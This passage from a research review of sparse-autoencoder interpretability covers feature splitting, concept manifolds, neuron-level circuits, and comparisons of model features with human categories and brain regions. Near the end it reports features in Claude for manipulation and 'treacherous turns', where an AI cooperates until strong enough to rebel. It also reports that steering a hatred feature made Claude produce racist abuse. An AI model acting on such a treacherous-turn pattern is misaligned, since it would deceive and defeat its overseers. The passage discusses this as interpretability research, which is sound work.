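They reconcile this with feature splitting using an example about pets. With room for one entry, an SAE learns a blend that is active for all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. On this account, a single San Francisco feature should eventually return if the dictionary keeps growing and the SAE can use enough features at once.

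One test of the theory used two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. As the theory predicts, a feature for the prefix "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and narrower features such as "ab" and "ap" took over, then recovered in the largest dictionaries. The dip vanished when the smaller dictionaries could use more features at once, so an overly strict sparsity setting may cause much of the splitting.

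These figures are compatible with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, because common features tend to recur and make up most of a small dictionary, while two large dictionaries also contain many rare features that often don't recur. But a feature can recur without being one of the model's own units, since all these SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions. The tests also didn't cover models that generate text or check whether changing a feature changes what a model does.

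Peng and colleagues hypothesize that people and language models may arrive at similar concepts because both need to describe many situations, using only a few units for each. This would explain why so many features are readable.

### Concepts that aren't single directions

An SAE feature can only add more or less of one direction. That suits a concept that varies only in degree, such as Arabic script, but not one whose values form a circle, such as the days of the week.

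Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one detail, such as the day, a colour, a temperature or a person's age. The model's activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces (the "manifolds" of the title), with similar values close together. Moving an activation gradually from Wednesday's position to Thursday's changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests the model uses this arrangement.

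An SAE can represent such a curve in two ways. A few features can jointly span the flat space that contains it, so that none of them means much alone, or each feature can cover one stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs mix the two, dividing some stretches very finely and covering others with several redundant features. In artificial data made from known curves, the SAEs did best with about four features active at a time.

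This may be another reason why dictionaries differ between seeds, since a circle can be divided in many equally good ways. It may also be why steering sometimes fails, because turning up one feature can push the activation off the curve, to a point with no ordinary meaning in the model.

In this case, the method can make a model look less humanlike than it is. A dictionary with separate entries for Tuesday and Wednesday hides the order of the days, which people know and the model seems to represent. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can produce such curves if they tend to be active together, and have found small groups of features that reproduce the curves for dates and colours. If so, a dictionary may still contain the whole concept, but only someone who looks at the right group of features will see it.

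### Back to neurons

Researchers accepted these complications because individual neurons seemed unreadable. Work from 2026 suggests that they gave up on neurons too early.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, for instance to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". They let a chosen set of neurons work normally, held all the others at their average values, and measured how strongly the model still favored the right verb. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly normal result, so the task takes about as few neurons as SAE features.

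Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the layer's output, which mixes the values of many neurons. Using the neurons' own values made the set of neurons needed about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's importance removed the remaining difference. Arora and colleagues also gave the model a city and asked for the capital of its state. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step of finding the state, and changing them changed the answer.

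A behaviour can depend on few neurons even if each has several unrelated functions in other texts. Cammarata addresses this more directly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, where he estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. This is compatible with superposition, which also requires such overlaps to be rare, because the neuron could still contribute different concepts in different texts.

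If most neurons are readable, dictionary learning can't be the only reason models seem to contain humanlike concepts. Neurons are part of the model, so they don't depend on an SAE's seed or dictionary size, although people can still mislabel them. But neurons can't replace SAEs everywhere. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The numbers in that total aren't the outputs of individual neurons, so researchers need another way to choose which units to read there.

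## Comparisons with human categories, and what the labels add

Even if all of a model's features were readable, they might not be organised the way people organise concepts. Templeton and colleagues examined this informally in Claude 3 Sonnet by checking which features have similar directions. The nearest neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature included features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Around a feature for immunology, features for specific diseases formed one group and those for techniques such as vaccines formed another. Legal immunity was well away from both groups.

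A person might arrange these topics in much the same way, but the researchers chose which neighbourhoods to describe and had no human data to compare them with.

### Robins and penguins

Since the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and other psychologists have asked people how well various things represent their categories. People know that robins and penguins are both birds, but they consider a robin more typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic datasets from this research, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the activations of more than 40 language models, without using SAEs.

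To test category boundaries, an algorithm grouped the items by the similarity of their activations, and the groups were compared with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers, so they broadly separate categories such as birds and furniture. Model size mattered little, since BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger.

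To test typicality, they measured how similar each item was to the name of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's typicality ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best tended to match people's ratings less well.

This test may underestimate the models. The psychologists asked people a question, whereas Shani and colleagues measured distances between activations. A model could have learned that robins are typical birds without storing "robin" especially close to "bird".

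Shani and colleagues also argue that models tend to form compact categories, while people keep richer and less efficient ones. Their efficiency score partly depends on the distances between members of a group in the model's activations. The algorithm that formed the model's groups minimises those distances, so human categories were almost bound to score worse. Their lower score is therefore weak evidence that people and models think differently.

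### Does a dictionary bring out the human categories?

An SAE might reveal structure that raw activations hide. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the comparison with sets of active features. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ..." and listed the features that were active on it. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets for two words, their similarity is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

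or the number of features active on both words divided by the number active on at least one. If "robin" activates 60 features, "bird" activates 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30/80, or about 0.38.

The main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 270M, but the appendix covers models up to 100 times larger. The table shows how well each model's groups matched the human categories, using the best layer and the best available SAE.

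| Model | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The SAE features did slightly better in the three largest Gemma models and worse everywhere else. The small gains may be partly luck, since each Gemma model had six SAEs to choose from. Overall, the dictionaries don't make human category boundaries any clearer.

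The SAE features' correlation with human typicality ratings was close to zero for most categories and remained weak in the larger models. The features' similarities agreed much better with those of the raw activations, so the dictionaries seem to inherit the model's arrangement, including its lack of typicality by this measure.

The measure counts a feature as either active or inactive, so it discards how strongly the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a feature may respond most strongly to central examples of its concept and more weakly to related ones. If so, the activation strengths that Bolik and colleagues ignored could reflect typicality. But raw activations include all that information, and they also did poorly.

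### The yellow shovel

A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if features combined in the same way, "yellow shovel" would keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues tested this with 200 nouns, putting one to five adjectives before each and checking which features were active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically turned off 20–60% of the noun's original features, and the loss grew with the number of adjectives. By contrast, SAEs mostly kept the expected features on artificial activations that the researchers had built by adding known directions.

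Some of this loss may be harmless. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. Some features may also respond to wording, such as a noun directly after "a", and these should switch off when an adjective comes between the two words. The loss rate includes these features as well as any features for shovels. Adjectives also change what people imagine. A yellow shovel, for example, is more likely to be a child's toy.

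Still, the losses are large enough that we shouldn't read the active features as a simple list of the concepts in a phrase.

### Features and brain regions

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, report a more humanlike result. They used brain scans of eight people who had each listened to about six hours of stories, and ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the same stories. GPT-4 sorted the model's SAE features into types, such as grammatical and semantic. The researchers divided the semantic features into five groups: concrete things, events, emotions, social and mental life, and places.

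Earlier brain research had linked these kinds of meaning to particular regions. There were five kinds and five regions, and Guo and colleagues marked ten of the 25 possible pairings in advance as expected matches. They then measured how well each kind of feature predicted activity in each region. The rank correlation between the expected and observed patterns was 0.72. The highest possible correlation was about 0.85, because the expected pattern only divides the pairings into ten matches and 15 others. With people's ratings of individual words, such as how concrete or emotional they are, the correlation was only 0.31.

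The features therefore carry information that simple word ratings don't capture. But the result shows only that large groups of features, those for places and those for emotions, help predict activity in different parts of the brain. This is much weaker than showing that any single feature matches a human concept. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was also modest, at most 0.14 for any pairing.

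The sorting of features is another weak point. According to the paper's text, human annotators relabelled 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic, but its breakdown for the main layer implies 18%. Random mistakes probably don't explain the result, since the correlation was still 0.58 after the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% of the features. A bias that GPT-4 shares with GPT-2 would be harder to detect. When Guo and colleagues instead grouped the features using properties that people list for everyday objects, the correlation was 0.54.

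### Who supplies the categories?

GPT-4's role in the brain study illustrates a wider problem. Nearly all labels come from people or from language models trained on people's writing. If these labelers can only describe features in familiar terms, the dictionary will look familiar even if the categories of the model being studied are not.

Researchers also choose which features to show. Templeton and colleagues picked their first four examples because they were straightforward to interpret, and warn that these don't represent the whole dictionary. They often found features by searching for an expected topic. They wrote several prompts about it, or had Claude write them (one topic was "AIs pretending to be good"), and looked for features that were active on all of them but not on contrasting prompts. Such a search is very likely to return something that fits the topic.

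Even on a single prompt, anyone comparing features with human categories has to choose which features to compare. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature was the famous Golden Gate Bridge feature. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of bridges, and the names of landmarks. All five make sense to a person, but only the first matches a single thing that people would name.

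Expectations can affect how researchers score whole dictionaries, too. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took 61 known categories, such as the sentiment of a text, and tested whether a dictionary had a single feature that could identify each one. A dictionary got no credit for useful categories that weren't on the list. The researchers acknowledged that the test "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". Even a label that scores well can be too broad, as "stop" was for the "don't stop" feature.

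The gap between label and evidence matters most when a feature sounds dangerous. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude for manipulation, for biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and for treacherous turns, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to rebel. People write about these topics, and a model that predicts their writing needs some way to represent them, so finding these features does not show that Claude was plotting something.

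The researchers distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. They don't think the mere existence of features for concepts like lying should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. When they steered Claude by setting a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, it alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, but this doesn't show that Claude would produce such abuse in normal use. To find out, researchers would need to study when these features are active without steering.

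### Evidence that doesn't depend on the labels

The objection has limits, because researchers can test labels on text that wasn't used to write them and check them by steering. They can also select features by their effect on the model's output before considering whether people can interpret them.

Templeton and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then ranked the active features by how much each contributed to the answer, "Sacramento". The top five were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which are the steps a person might go through. Looking only at the most active features would probably have missed some of these, since the California feature ranked 97th by activation. When the researchers asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California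 feature had little effect. They call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

Researchers' expectations also can't easily explain features that surprise them. The best example, from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, is a feature that is active on base64 strings encoding readable text. Base64 writes every three bytes of data as four characters from a set of 64.

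Text encoded in base64 has a pattern, although base64 looks like gibberish to most people whatever it encodes. The computer codes for lower-case English letters all begin with the bits 011, so a group that encodes three of these letters always starts with Y, Z, a, b, c, d or e, and the second character can only be one of eight. For example, "the" becomes "dGhl" and "cat" becomes "Y2F0". If the data is random, any of the 64 characters can appear in any position. A model that recognises encoded text can therefore predict what comes next much better.

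English has no everyday word for this category, so the researchers had to infer the label from the feature's behaviour. Anyone can check the label by decoding the strings. This is good evidence that SAEs don't simply return what people expect. But it also shows that a feature can be understandable to people and useful to the model without matching a category people ordinarily use.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for this kind of discovery. When researchers already know which concept they want, simpler methods often do better. In one evaluation they cite, which covered 113 tasks such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers using SAE features didn't outperform those using raw activations. This fits what Bolik and colleagues found for category boundaries.

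SAEs and closely related methods can suggest answers that researchers wouldn't have thought to test. In one study, a model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, a feature was already active for "rabbit", the word that would end that line. When the model added 36 and 59, one active feature was for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50.

Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when researchers couldn't have named it as the answer in advance, even if it is as familiar as a rabbit. Their method uses a language model to describe each feature in ordinary words, and a feature that no description fits gets a low score. The method can therefore reveal unexpected uses of familiar concepts, but it is poorly suited to finding concepts that people don't have.

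### Why concepts and features may not match one to one

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of examples it applies to. The human concept of a tiger is the set of inputs about tigers, and a feature's concept is the set of inputs on which it is active. Labeling a feature means looking for a human concept whose set matches the feature's, and there may not be one. For example, three features might all be active on every input about tigers, while one of them is also active on inputs about cars. The feature that is also active on cars is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people have words for.

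Geometry can prevent a single feature from matching a concept perfectly. A feature in a ReLU SAE is active when the activation lies on one side of a flat boundary. If other concepts surround a concept, no single boundary can separate it from them, but several boundaries together may enclose it. In an artificial example, the best single feature matched a surrounded concept with a score of about 0.4 out of 1, while a combination of seven features scored about 0.9.

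Zhang and colleagues also tested 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on the first letters of tokens, which are concepts with exact definitions. For each letter, they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. One feature for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to respond to a "b" somewhere near the start. A rule describing this feature scored 0.93 on tokens set aside for testing but only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary, which shows that a label can pass a test on unseen examples and still be a poor description.

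Spelling is probably a hard case, because the model receives tokens rather than letters. The researchers found more familiar structure when they looked for broader features that covered most of a narrower feature's tokens. When the broader feature was still fairly specific, about 70% of the pairs had a relationship people would recognise, such as Reuters and CNN belonging to news media. But 87% of the narrower features fell under a very broad feature instead. Features for weekdays often didn't fall under the feature for time.

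Some categories appeared only when Zhang and colleagues combined features. For example, one feature was for forms of "add" and another was for sorting verbs, and the tokens that activated both were about adding, inserting and deleting. Other combinations made no sense, even when their features were often active together. If a model spreads its concepts over features in this way, a search for a single "dog" feature could fail even though the model can tell dogs from everything else.
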